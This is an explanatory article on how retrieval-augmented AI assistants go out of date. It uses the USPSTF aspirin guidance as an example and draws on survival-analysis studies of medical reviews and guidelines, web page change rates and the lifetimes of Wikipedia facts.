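# How fast grounded AI assistants go out of date, and how staleness can be detected

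## What can go out of date, and how lifetimes are measured

A grounded AI assistant answers questions using documents it fetches for each question as well as what its language model learned in training. Most such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents, the corpus, and passes the best-matching passages to the model to answer from. The number of American clinicians using one such service, OpenEvidence, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, counted monthly, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026) explains that users type a question in ordinary language and get back a summary with a linked list of references.

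Fetching documents improves the answers. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) asked a range of models 130 questions drawn from 13 recent American neurology guidelines, four times each. GPT-4o gave a fully correct answer 60% of the time on its own and 87% of the time with the guidelines in a searchable store. But the assistant then depends on its documents, which can go out of date. The model ages too, because its training data stop at some date. An assistant can therefore repeat advice that was right three years ago, cite a genuine source for it, and appear up to date.

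Some of the best measurements of how fast information goes out of date come from medicine, where researchers have timed how long reviews and guidelines stay valid.

### One question, from source to answer

Suppose a 62-year-old has no history of heart disease, no special risk of bleeding, and a 10% or greater risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that issues advice on preventive care, has changed its advice on whether this person should start taking daily low-dose aspirin. Its *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer* (2016) called this an individual decision for people aged 60 to 69 at this level of risk. Its *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022) recommended against starting at 60 or older.

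A crawler or a member of staff copies the panel's web page into the corpus. Software splits the copy into passages and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. The index is the searchable store of these vectors. When the question comes in, the software turns it into a vector too and picks the passages whose vectors are nearest to it. The model receives those passages with the question and writes the answer, which may also draw on its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can state from its trained weights without any document.

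Information can go out of date at four points along this path, starting with the evidence itself. Three large randomized trials of aspirin in people without known cardiovascular disease, with more than 47,000 patients in total, appeared within a few weeks in autumn 2018. MDedge (2019) quoted Patrick O'Gara, a past president of the American College of Cardiology, telling a conference that the short answer on whether aspirin was safe and effective for this purpose was no. From that autumn, the Task Force's 2016 advice rested on old evidence, although its text had not changed.

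Publishers also take time to update their advice after new evidence appears. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association had narrowed their aspirin advice by March 2019, as I.M. Matters' *New guideline recommends low-dose aspirin for many fewer patients* (2019) reports. The Task Force finalized a research plan in May 2020, posted a draft in October 2021 and published its new statement in April 2022, about three and a half years after the trials. An assistant that fetched the Task Force's page live in 2021 would have accurately reported the 2016 advice, and refreshing its corpus more often would not have helped. The choice of publisher also mattered, because the US Food and Drug Administration had advised the public against aspirin for preventing a first heart attack or stroke in 2014. *Rethinking Aspirin for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* concluded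 that the new trials fitted that caution better than the Task Force's recommendation.

After April 2022, any fault shifts to the index. The 2016 page is still online, and the Task Force has added a notice at the top that the recommendation is out of date, with a pointer to its replacement. But a copy crawled before the replacement lacks the notice, and an index that splits the page into passages can separate the notice from the recommendation. The old advice also remains in the USPSTF's *Aspirin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer*, a short announcement on the panel's site, and in a journal reprint under the same title (2016).

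Some assistants are designed to search stored copies of web pages. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting for organizations with strict data rules that limits ChatGPT's searches to pages OpenAI has already saved. These pages may be older than the live versions, OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh any particular page on a schedule, and the results may not show when a page was saved. Searches in Amazon's Bedrock service also use a stored snapshot of the web by default. In contrast, OpenAI's *web search* documentation for developers lists live access as the default and saved pages as an option.

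Similarity search does little to distinguish an old version of a document from the new one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the policy is almost equally similar to both versions, so the software needs some other signal to pick the one in force.

The last place is the model's weights. A model's training cutoff is the stated end date of its training data, and a model with a cutoff before April 2022 can have been trained only on the old Task Force advice. A later cutoff doesn't guarantee current answers, because the older text is still in the data. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from differences between successive guideline versions, and GPT-5, working without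 documents, chose the outdated recommendation 15% of the time. When the weights and the retrieved passage disagree, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that a model may keep using its old training knowledge or defer too much to a flawed document.

Outdated information from the model and from the retrieval system looks alike to a reader. Masanneck and colleagues list it as an error under both. One answer drew on a 2010 protocol for determining brain death from the model's training, while the retrieval errors came from older or contradictory sources that displaced the current guideline. With some products, a reader could not easily tell the two apart even in principle. OpenEvidence's chief executive has confirmed that its model trained on the full text of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the company also has a licence for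 the journal's content, so the same article could reach an answer through both training and retrieval.

### Superseded, incomplete, or merely old

An answer is stale if it was once correct or complete but no longer is when the question is asked. It may be superseded, meaning it conflicts with a later version or finding, or incomplete, meaning what it says is still correct but it lacks newer evidence.

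The 2016 aspirin page contains examples of both. Its advice for people in their sixties is superseded, and so is its claim that aspirin reduces colorectal cancer, for which the Task Force in 2022 found the evidence inadequate. For people of 70 and over the panel had made no recommendation in 2016 because it had too little evidence. By 2022 it could count more than 37,000 participants of that age in the trials, and it advised against starting. Someone who relies on the old page at 72 gets no wrong instruction but misses a warning. (The boundary is not perfectly clean. "The evidence is insufficient" is also a claim, and it had become false.)

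The harm staleness does depends partly on how often each condition arises. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of clinical guidelines and sorted 1,709 changes into 12 forms. Additions were the most common, with 541, or nearly a third. In those cases, an assistant working from the older version would mostly leave something out. Changes to a dose, a threshold or the group of eligible patients are more likely to make the older text wrong. Systematic reviews, which pool all the trials on a question, seem to change their message even less often. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites studies of updated reviews from Cochrane, a large international producer of such reviews. Only 3% to 9% of them came to different results and conclusions, so a review that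 lacks the latest trials is often still right.

Measurements should also separate stale answers from failures to find the fact, because the two need different fixes. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of the memory stores that AI agents keep, scores them separately for this reason.

Individual statements in a document can go out of date while others stay current, so the document's date is only a rough guide to staleness. In 2016 the Task Force suggested 81 mg a day as a practical dose for people who do take aspirin, and in 2022 it suggested the same dose again. That line of the 2016 page is still current, though the panel has reversed advice a few paragraphs away. Dates on answers have the same limitation. Martyniuk and McNeil asked OpenEvidence and UpToDate, an established reference work for clinicians, about cervical screening. The UpToDate article had been updated in March 2026 and cited work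 going back to 1984. OpenEvidence's answer carried the date on which the software generated it, which doesn't show how old any of its contents are.

A checker needs a statement's validity interval, the period between the dates when it starts and stops applying. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) use these intervals in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They established when each of 50 outdated recommendations had stopped applying, then asked the same question with the same document at one date inside the interval and one outside it. The document is good evidence at the first date and stale at the second. By the Task Force's calendar, its advice to people in their sixties applied from 11 April 2016 to 26 April 2022.

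### Estimating lifetimes when some items are still valid

One interval can't show how long guidelines last in general, so a researcher has to follow many of them. Some will still be valid when the study ends, and their full lifetimes will be unknown. Leaving these out would bias the estimate towards short lifetimes, because longer-lasting guidelines are more likely to still be valid at that point.

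Cancer researchers face the same difficulty with patients who are alive at the end of a trial, and they handle it with survival analysis. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the basic ideas. A study defines an event, such as death or relapse, and a starting point from which to measure time. For guidelines, the event is becoming outdated. An item that has not had the event by the last observation is censored, or more exactly right-censored, meaning that its true lifetime is longer than the recorded one by an unknown amount. The survival function S(t) is the probability that an item lasts beyond age t.

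The standard way to estimate S(t) is the Kaplan–Meier method. It moves along the time axis and recalculates only when an event happens. At each event time it takes the items still under observation just before, finds the share of them that come through, and multiplies that share into the running total:

S(t_j) = S(t_{j−1}) × (1 − d_j / n_j)

Here n_j is the number of items still valid and under observation just before time t_j, d_j is the number that become outdated at that time, and S starts at 1. A censored item counts in n_j until its observation ends, and its removal does not lower the estimate.

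Suppose a researcher tracks five guidelines. Three become outdated, in years 1, 3 and 5. The other two are still valid when last checked, in years 4 and 6.

| Year | What happens | Under observation just before | Share that comes through | Estimated share still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One becomes outdated | 5 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | One becomes outdated | 4 | 3/4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Last check of one, still valid | 3 | no change | 0.6 |
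| 5 | One becomes outdated | 2 | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| 6 | Last check of one, still valid | 1 | no change | 0.3 |

The median survival is the earliest time at which the estimate is 0.5 or lower, here 5 years. Cruder methods give shorter medians. Dropping the two censored guidelines leaves lifetimes of 1, 3 and 5 years, with a median of 3 years. Treating them as if they expired on the day of their last check gives a median of 4 years.

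The drop at year 5 is large because only two guidelines remained. Survival curves generally have this weakness at their right-hand end, where few subjects are left. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* passes on the advice to stop the estimate when only 10% to 20% of a large sample, or fewer than ten subjects in a small study, are still under observation. Under that rule, nobody would draw any of the five-guideline curve, which is a teaching example.

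Survival covers an item's whole life up to a given age, while the hazard is the rate at which items still valid at that age become stale. In the example, one guideline in five expires at year 1, one in four at year 3 and one in two at year 5, which resembles a rising hazard but could easily be chance with so few guidelines. If the hazard rises with age, older documents deserve more suspicion. If it falls, a document that has lasted its first few years is less likely to go stale soon than a new one. With a constant hazard h, the survival function is S(t) = e^(−ht) and the median lifetime is 0.693/h, so a hazard of 0.14 a year gives a median of about five years. A guideline that has already lasted five years would then have the same prospects as one published today.

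Researchers compare two groups by dividing one hazard by the other, which gives the hazard ratio. In a lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues use as an example, the hazard ratio for relapse was 0.58 when chemotherapy was added to radiotherapy. This means that patients still free of relapse had a 42% lower risk at any given time than similar patients on radiotherapy alone. The median time to relapse was 402 days with chemotherapy and 232 days without it. If one specialty's guidelines had a hazard ratio of 2 compared with another's, those still valid would go out of date at twice the rate. Their median lifetime would also be half as long if both hazards were constant, but might not be otherwise.

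These lifetime estimates assume that censoring is unrelated to how soon a guideline would have expired. That assumption can fail if an organization stops monitoring the topics that change too fast for it to keep up with. The censored guidelines are then the ones most likely to expire soon, and the estimated lifetimes are too long.

A measured lifetime also depends on what the study counted as "outdated". *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations* (Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues, 2013) describes a planned survival study of Spanish guidelines in which a recommendation expires when the first study appears that could trigger a change to it, whether or not anyone has made the change. The clock starts at the original literature search, which comes before publication. Other researchers apply a statistical test to the pooled results, and *A Comparison of Statistical Methods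 for Identifying Out-of-Date Systematic Reviews* (Pattanittum, Laopaiboon and colleagues, 2012) compared five such tests on the same group of Cochrane reviews. Counting from its publication in April 2016, the Task Force's aspirin advice to people in their sixties lasted about two and a half years if the 2018 trials made it outdated, and six years if it became outdated only when the panel replaced it.

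## How long medical reviews and guidelines stay valid

How long a publisher takes to replace a document depends on the publisher as well as the evidence. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) instead measured when new evidence appeared. The researchers took 100 systematic reviews from 1995 to 2005 that had appeared in ACP Journal Club, a digest of research for practising doctors. Each review pooled trials of a drug, device or procedure, and the typical one covered 13 studies and 2,663 participants. The researchers searched for later trials and recorded when the first update signal appeared, which could be a large shift in the pooled result or new information about harm or effectiveness that would matter to a doctor's decision.

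A signal appeared for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median survival without one was 5.5 years. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of medians that fit the data, was 4.6 to 7.6 years. Twenty-three reviews had a signal within two years of publication, including 15 within one year and seven that already had one at publication.

These counts allow a rough check on whether reviews go out of date faster as they get older. Of the 93 reviews that were sound at publication, about 9% drew a signal in their first year, and about 9% of the rest did so in their second. From then until the median, the rate was about 12% a year. With so few reviews, the difference could be chance, so a constant hazard of about 0.126 a year is a fair approximation. At that rate, if a corpus held equal numbers of reviews of every age up to ten years and none had been updated, about 43% would have a signal against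 them.

In a survey by the same research group, 13 of 19 organizations that fund or produce reviews said that more than 20% of their reviews were out of date, and six said at least half were. However, a signal does not prove that a review's main conclusion is wrong, and Shojania and colleagues judged the signals without specialists in each topic.

### When publishers revise their reviews

Other groups have timed actual revisions, mostly with Cochrane reviews, because the Cochrane Library records each version and its date. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results of Cochrane Pregnancy* (Jaidee, Moher and Laopaiboon, 2010) reports a median of 3.3 years from publication to first update among 101 reviews on pregnancy and childbirth. The analysis left out 165 of the collection's 276 completed reviews, which had never been updated. Leaving them out shortens the median, as in the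 five-guideline example, so the 3.3 years can't be compared directly with the 5.5 years.

A review could be updated while its old version was still valid. A quarter of the updates added no new trials. The pooled result changed in 54 reviews, but only two of those changed their conclusions. Original teams took a median of 2.5 years to update their reviews, compared with 8.6 years for reviews that passed to an entirely new team, though there were only three of these.

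Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, tested whether reviews are updated sooner when important new trials appear, using the 682 reviews that Cochrane published in 2010. By June 2017, 43% had been updated. Among the 171 with usable trial dates, 15 had a relevant new trial within a year of publication. The median time to update was 25 months for these 15 and 34 months for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The eight reviews whose conclusions changed took longer to update than the rest, 48 months against 33.

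Larger counts show long gaps between versions. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, traced 8,477 reviews and found that 64.3% had never been updated. Among those that had, the median interval between versions was 57.2 months. But Bastian, Doust and colleagues (2019), in *The epidemiology of systematic review updates*, concluded that most Cochrane reviews do get updated. They followed reviews that had all been updated in 2003 for 15 years, whereas the larger count includes reviews from 2024 that had hardly had time for an update. Even in this group, the median time since the last update had reached seven years by the end of 2018.

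Li and colleagues add that a review without an update may still be current, because no important study may have appeared.

### Guidelines as whole documents

The guideline figure that corresponds to Shojania's comes from a study of guidelines issued by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues assessed 17 AHRQ guidelines that were still in circulation. They wrote to all 170 members of the original expert panels, of whom 71% replied, and searched for evidence published up to March 2000. According to the agency's report *Current Validity of AHRQ Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2002), the search was deliberately limited to guidelines, editorials and reviews, and for some topics to selected journals.

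Of 17 medical guidelines, seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were still valid. The researchers could reach no conclusion on the remaining one. They estimated that half of such guidelines were out of date after 5.8 years (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.6) and a tenth after 3.6 years (2.6 to 4.6).

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) produces the guidelines the National Health Service uses as its reference for treatment. Alderson, Alderson and Tan (2014), in *Median life span of a cohort...*, estimated that NICE guidelines stay up to date for a median of 60 months (51 to 69) and that about 86% are still up to date three years after publication.

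Both sets of guidelines went out of date slowly at first, then faster. If the AHRQ guidelines had kept expiring at the rate of their first 3.6 years, their median life would have been nearly 24 years, but 40% of them expired in the next 2.2 years. Of the NICE guidelines, 14% expired in the first three years and another 36% in the following two. A rising expiry rate makes sense if a panel tolerates a few small changes and calls for an update once enough of them accumulate.

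It may also come partly from the assessment schedule. NICE at that time assessed its guidelines three years after publication, and a guideline is less likely to count as outdated before anyone has checked it. The AHRQ sample was also small, and different results for two or three of its 17 guidelines would have moved the curve noticeably. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines*, a review of this literature, lists two even smaller early assessments, one of six prevention topics with a time to update of six years and one of a single obesity guideline with a time to update of three years.

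### Single recommendations

An assistant usually retrieves a passage, so how long a single recommendation stays valid is more relevant than how long a whole guideline does. The Spanish study planned by Martínez García and colleagues measured this for 113 recommendations from four national guidelines, on depression in adults, prostate cancer, stroke prevention and childhood obesity. The researchers used the term "key reference" for a publication that made a recommendation out of date.

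The researchers repeated the original literature searches and found 39,136 references, of which 668 concerned the sampled recommendations and 69 were key. Those 69 affected 25 recommendations, or 22% of the sample. Counting from the original search, 92.0% of the recommendations were still valid after one year, 85.7% after two, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four. The researchers also planned to estimate the median lifetime but could not, because most of the recommendations were still valid when the study ended.

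The share of remaining recommendations that went out of date each year fell from 8.0% in the first year to 4.3% in the fourth, possibly because those on the most unsettled topics go out of date first. But these percentages represent only about nine and four recommendations, which is weak evidence of a trend.

Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared consecutive editions of 11 guidelines from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association. They looked only at class I recommendations, the strongest grade, which means doctors should carry out a procedure or give a treatment. Of 619 such recommendations, the next edition kept 80.0%, downgraded or reversed 9.2% and omitted 10.8%.

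The share of recommendations kept ranged from 15.4% in one guideline to 94.1% in another, so the average describes few guidelines well. Omissions are also hard to interpret, because a panel may drop a recommendation that is wrong, that everyone already follows, or that another guideline now covers. The time between editions varied, so the comparison doesn't show how many years a recommendation lasts.

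Recommendations made during the COVID-19 pandemic had the shortest lifetimes. The publisher of a living guideline monitors it continuously and changes individual recommendations when the evidence justifies it. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed NICE's 26 living guidelines on COVID-19 from March 2020 to August 2022. Staff searched for new evidence every week and checked ongoing trials every month. The 1,182 recommendations had a median life of 739 days, or about two years.

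That median needs careful interpretation because a quarter of all the recommendations expired between day 739 and day 781, which suggests that NICE retired many of them together. The researchers counted both withdrawal and the merging of one guideline into another as expiry. They note that withdrawal was common among recommendations on how to organize services, which made up 620 of the 1,182.

The 954 updates and withdrawals included 163 small edits, such as a repaired link or a clearer sentence. A "major" update meant a new evidence review, even if the wording did not change. The figures for treatments are more informative about the science. Recommendations on drugs had a median life of 335 days, and a quarter of them lasted 161 days or less. Recommendations on non-drug treatments, such as breathing support, had a median life of 775 days.

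NICE also acted quickly once it had a reason to, publishing the update or withdrawal an average of 29 days after the trigger. The average was 23 days for drug recommendations, 42 for diagnosis and 48 for recommendations about patients' experience of care. NICE could act this quickly because it had a standing expert panel and data that other organizations had already collected.

### Why the figures differ

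The table puts the studies side by side. Only some of the lifetimes are medians, and two rows contain no lifetime at all.

| Study | What the researchers followed | What ended a life | Clock starts at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shojania and colleagues | 100 reviews, 1995–2005 | New evidence that met set criteria | Publication | Median 5.5 years; 23% expired within 2 years |
| Jaidee and colleagues | 101 updated Cochrane reviews | Publication of an update | Publication | Median 3.3 years, leaving out reviews with no update |
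| Bashir and colleagues | 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010 | Literature search for an update | Publication | 43% updated by June 2017 |
| Shekelle and colleagues | 17 AHRQ guidelines | New evidence plus expert judgement | Not stated in the summary figures | Half expired by 5.8 years, a tenth by 3.6 |
| Alderson and colleagues | NICE guidelines | Guideline no longer up to date | Publication | Median 5 years; 14% expired by 3 years |
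| Spanish recommendations study | 113 recommendations from 4 guidelines | First study that could trigger a change | Original literature search | 22% expired by 4 years; median not reached |
| Neuman and colleagues | 619 cardiology recommendations | Change or omission in the next edition | None; compares editions | 80.0% kept |
| McFarlane and colleagues | 1,182 COVID-19 recommendations | Published update, edit or withdrawal | Publication | Median 739 days |

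Much of the variation in these estimates comes from how each group defined "out of date", and results can differ widely even within one set of guidelines. In the Spanish study, clinical experts knew of relevant new studies for 56% of all 249 recommendations but thought only 27% warranted an update. The formal search and assessment found that 22% of the sampled recommendations needed an update. Only one of the sampled recommendations, on drug treatment for depression, had new evidence that reversed the direction of its advice.

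So the share that is "out of date" after about four years ranges from 56% to about 1%, depending on how much has to change to count. The clinical experts and the methodologist also agreed little on which references were key, scoring between 0.1 and 0.2 on the usual scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The confidence interval of a survival curve built on expert judgement therefore accounts for the error from sampling only some guidelines, but not for the chance that another panel would have dated the same guideline's expiry differently or judged it still valid.

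How long a guideline stays valid depends on whether you count the whole guideline or its individual recommendations. The four Spanish guidelines had about 62 recommendations each. If each recommendation had a 92% chance of lasting a year, independently of the others, the chance that all 62 would last would be 0.92^62, or under 1%. If one outdated recommendation made a whole guideline out of date, almost every guideline would be out of date within a year, even though most of its recommendations would still be valid. The medians of five to six years for whole guidelines reflect a looser rule, in which somebody decides that enough has changed.

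Removing a whole guideline from a grounded assistant's corpus because part of it has expired would also remove a good deal of current advice, but keeping it because it is "still valid" overall would leave some expired advice in place.

The choice of starting date can double a short-term figure. Within two years of publication, 23% of Shojania's reviews had a signal. Within two years of the end of the literature search, the figure was 11%, because the search had finished well before the review appeared. The Spanish figures are also counted from the search, and 14% of recommendations had expired by two years. Measured the same way, single Spanish recommendations and whole reviews went out of date at fairly similar rates. Counting from publication would have made the reviews look much worse.

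*Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines* reports a median of 25 months from literature search to publication in Germany. On the Spanish curve, about one recommendation in seven would have expired in that time. This is only an illustration, because the two countries' guidelines differ, but it explains how a newly published document can already contain stale advice.

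### What shortens a life

In Shojania's sample, reviews on cardiovascular topics went out of date faster, with a hazard ratio of 2.70 (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 5.34). So did reviews whose original trials disagreed by more than chance would explain (heterogeneity), with a ratio of 2.15 (1.12 to 4.11). A fuller write-up of the same study gives ratios of 3.26 and 2.23 for these two factors, and reports that reviews with more than 13 studies lasted longer, with a ratio of 0.55. A new trial larger than any previous one slightly shortened a review's life, but such a trial can't be known about when the review is published. The median life of cardiovascular reviews was 2.9 years (1.1 to 5.3) in one published estimate.

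No characteristic of the original review significantly predicted a signal within two years, though only 23 reviews had one, so the study could easily have missed a modest predictor. Still, someone maintaining a corpus could not use the published text of reviews to tell which would go out of date first. The hazard ratios are useful for setting priorities across a large collection, where a twofold or threefold difference in the average rate matters.

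Recommendations go out of date faster in active fields. In the Spanish study, those that attracted more new research were more likely to need an update, and they made up 18 of the 25 that expired. Topic, strength of recommendation and purpose made no detectable difference. This does not contradict the finding about heart disease, because the study covered only four guidelines with 25 expired recommendations and could have missed even a large difference between topics.

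Stronger evidence has been linked to both longer and shorter validity. Among the cardiology recommendations, those with stronger evidence lasted longer. Later editions kept 90.5% of recommendations based on several randomized studies, 81.0% of those based on one trial or observational data, and 73.7% of those based on opinion. After adjusting for differences between guidelines, Neuman and colleagues found that opinion-based recommendations had about three times the odds of being downgraded, reversed or omitted.

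In the COVID-19 guidelines, recommendations based on numerical evidence expired soonest, with a median life of 321 days, compared with 739 days for those based on committee consensus. Part of the gap arises because most consensus recommendations covered services and other matters that change slowly. But among treatment recommendations alone, the median was still 205 days for those based on numerical evidence and 354 days for those based on consensus.

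A likely explanation is how mature the evidence was. Several large trials that agree tend to settle a question in cardiology, where the research goes back decades. In 2020 and 2021, numerical evidence on a COVID-19 drug often came from the first few trials, while more were still under way. If that is right, a label such as "based on randomized trials" is a poor guide to how long advice will last unless one also knows how many trials are still running.

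Later researchers have had more success predicting which conclusions will change, using information about the new evidence. *A rule based approach for automatically extracting data* (2020) describes software trained on Cochrane reviews and their updates. Its best model was right for 80.8% of the reviews it had not seen. Given one review whose conclusion changed and one whose conclusion did not, it would rate the first as higher risk about 80% of the time. The most useful input was a score for how well the review covered the evidence. Because so few reviews change their conclusions, even a model this accurate could raise many false alarms for each correct warning.

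### Other fields and today's pace of publication

All of these figures come from some of the best-maintained documents in medicine. Shojania's reviews had been selected by a digest for their quality, and the guideline studies cover national bodies and major professional societies. These studies did not cover weaker reviews, hospital protocols or drug-company summaries, which may stay valid for more or less time. Even within medicine, the hazard of going out of date was more than twice as high for cardiovascular topics as for others, which is a reason not to apply a five-year median to software manuals or tax law.

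The samples are also old. The reviews behind the 5.5-year figure appeared between 1995 and 2005, the AHRQ assessment stopped in March 2000, and the Spanish searches ended in 2012. Researchers now publish far more. If the rate at which reviews go out of date rose in proportion to the number of relevant trials, doubling the number of trials would cut the median from 5.5 years to about 2.75.

That is probably too pessimistic, because most new papers don't change any recommendations. In the Spanish searches, only 2.4% of references were relevant to any recommendation in the guidelines, and about one in ten of those for the sampled recommendations was key. New research can also settle a question, after which further trials rarely change the advice. How long reviews and guidelines stay valid depends on how often decisive studies appear, and the total number of publications is a poor guide to that.

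Recent work helps only a little. The newest survival analysis, by McFarlane and colleagues (2024), covers a new disease with an unusually fast stream of trials, and they warn against applying its lifetimes to other subjects. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined 25 reviews that authors had promised to keep continuously up to date. By June 2023, 13 had never been updated, and for the others the median gap between versions was 410 days.

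De Silva and colleagues compared the trials included in 16 of the reviews with a list kept for Australia's COVID-19 guidelines. The reviews had already dealt with 118 of the listed trials but were missing another 119 that were available and possibly relevant. The missing trials had more than 36,000 participants. Most of the review authors interviewed by the team accepted that their searches were out of date but believed that their conclusions still held. The team did not add the missing trials to the pooled results, so it is unclear how many of these reviews had become wrong rather than just incomplete.

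## How fast web pages, reference articles and records change

Medical reviews and guidelines have median lifetimes of around five years, while many web pages change within weeks. An assistant may retrieve both kinds of document for the same question. Search engines had this problem long before AI assistants, because a search index is also a set of copies that can go out of date. For simplicity, their engineers assumed that each page changes at a constant rate, and this assumption is still common.

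### Measuring change on the web

In an early study, Junghoo Cho and Hector Garcia-Molina downloaded 720,000 pages from 270 popular servers every day for four months. They counted a page as changed if anything in its code was different. According to the summary in *A Large-Scale Study of the Evolution of Web Pages* (Fetterly, Manasse and colleagues, 2003), about 40% of the pages changed within a week and half within about 50 days. Half of the .com pages changed within 11 days, while .gov pages took the full four months to reach the same share.

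No single rate of change fits both overall figures. If every page had the same constant chance of changing each day, and 40% changed in the first week, half would have changed before day 10. The sample must have mixed pages that changed almost daily with pages that hardly changed.

Fetterly and colleagues crawled 151 million pages once a week for 11 weeks to measure how much each one changed. From one week to the next, 65.2% of pages were identical, and another 9.2% differed only in their layout code. Large pages changed more often than small ones, and a page's past changes were an excellent predictor of its future changes. German pages appeared to change far more than any others, with 27% undergoing a large or complete change every week. The researchers traced much of this to a single machine that served more than 15% of the German addresses and filled its pages with newly generated pornographic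 phrases to attract search engines. An average over a whole crawl may therefore be a poor guide to changes in the pages an assistant would want to cite.

In *How dynamic is the web?*, Brewington and Cybenko (2000) modelled web pages as changing at different rates. Their data covered over two million pages and came from a service that emailed people when pages they followed had changed. Each page in the model has its own constant hazard h, so the probability that it is still unchanged after time t is S(t) = e^(−ht). The average time between changes varies from page to page, with a median of 117 days.

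Assuming a constant hazard is convenient because a crawler then needs only one number per page, and *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) still relies on it. But the evidence for it came mostly from pages that changed often. The service detected no change in 56% of the pages it had checked at least six times, so the data could not show whether the hazard was constant for those pages. Changes also clustered in American working hours, which does not fit a constant hazard.

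Later researchers let a page's rate of change vary over time. Sanasam's *Estimating the Rate of Web Page Updates* estimates a local rate for each stretch of a page's history. *Look back, look around* (2021), which reviews this work, reports that an estimator based on the more flexible Weibull distribution had smaller errors than constant-rate methods on 27,000 pages crawled daily for two months.

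### When the risk of change depends on age

The Weibull survival function adds a second number to the exponential:

S(t) = e^(−(t/τ)^κ)

The scale τ is the age at which about 37% of items are still unchanged. The shape κ determines whether the hazard stays constant with age (κ = 1, an exponential curve), rises (κ > 1) or falls (κ < 1). When the hazard falls, items that have already lasted a long time are less likely to change soon, which some writers call the Lindy effect. The median lifetime is τ × 0.693^(1/κ), which is much shorter than τ when κ is small.

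Whole guidelines seem to go out of date at a rate that rises with age. A Weibull curve through the three-year and five-year figures for NICE's guidelines has a shape parameter of about 3, and any value above 1 means a rising rate.

The log-normal distribution, another option, assumes that the logarithms of the lifetimes follow a bell curve, so the hazard rises to a peak and then declines.

The hazard, meaning the daily rate of change among documents that haven't yet changed, can fall over time even if no individual document becomes more stable, because the fast-changing documents drop out first. Suppose half of a corpus has a half-life of 10 days and the other half 1,000 days, each with a constant hazard. At first, about 3.5% of the documents change per day. After 30 days, most of the fast ones have changed, so nearly nine in ten of the unchanged documents belong to the slow half, and the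 hazard has fallen to about 0.8% per day.

The same pattern appears when pages disappear. In the weekly crawl, 88% of pages were still available ten weeks after the first visit. At that rate, about one page in a thousand would remain after ten years. But *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were gone by October 2023, so 62% remained. The samples differ, and some pages missing early in the crawl were only temporarily unavailable, but the gap is far too wide for a single rate of loss to explain.

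In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) tested whether a single survival rate fits the sites in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many models' training data. They estimated the rate from the overlap between pairs of crawls and from the growth in the total number of sites seen. The two estimates disagreed, but they matched much more closely when the model treated about 40% of web domains as a permanent core and the rest as changing. The rate measures whether a site keeps appearing in the crawl, not whether its text stayed the same, and it depends partly on Common Crawl's choices about what to revisit.

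### Facts in Wikipedia and in simulated patient records

*Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) applied survival analysis to individual facts. It sampled 50 past versions of each of 107 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from DNA to the French Revolution. Software extracted the lead sentences, section summaries, categories and fields from the infobox (the panel of key facts beside an article), which gave 11,157 dated facts.

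A fact's life ends when a later version gives a meaningfully different value. The software judges the difference by turning both values into vectors and measuring the distance between them. An unchanged value confirms that the fact was still current on that date, and the analysis treats it as a censored lifetime. For example, if a patient's first blood pressure reading is 120/80, a second reading of 120/80 would confirm it, while a reading of 145/95 would replace it.

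The software then grouped facts that behaved alike. The table shows five of the groups. The last column gives the median of each fitted curve, calculated from its scale and shape.

| Group of Wikipedia facts | Share replaced | Observed median | Weibull scale τ | Shape κ | Median implied by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sentences | 90% | 48 days | 181 days | 0.353 | 64 days |
| Main article content | 81% | 80 days | 589 days | 0.329 | 193 days |
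| Reference material | 67% | 95 days | 2,553 days | 0.254 | about 600 days |
| Slow-changing content | 61% | 262 days | 3,393 days | 0.262 | about 840 days |
| Highly volatile content | 56% | 63 days | 12,059 days | 0.167 | about 1,340 days |

The scales of 181 days for lead sentences and 2,553 days for reference material are not typical lifetimes. The "highly volatile" group has the longest scale because many of its facts change quickly while the rest last for years.

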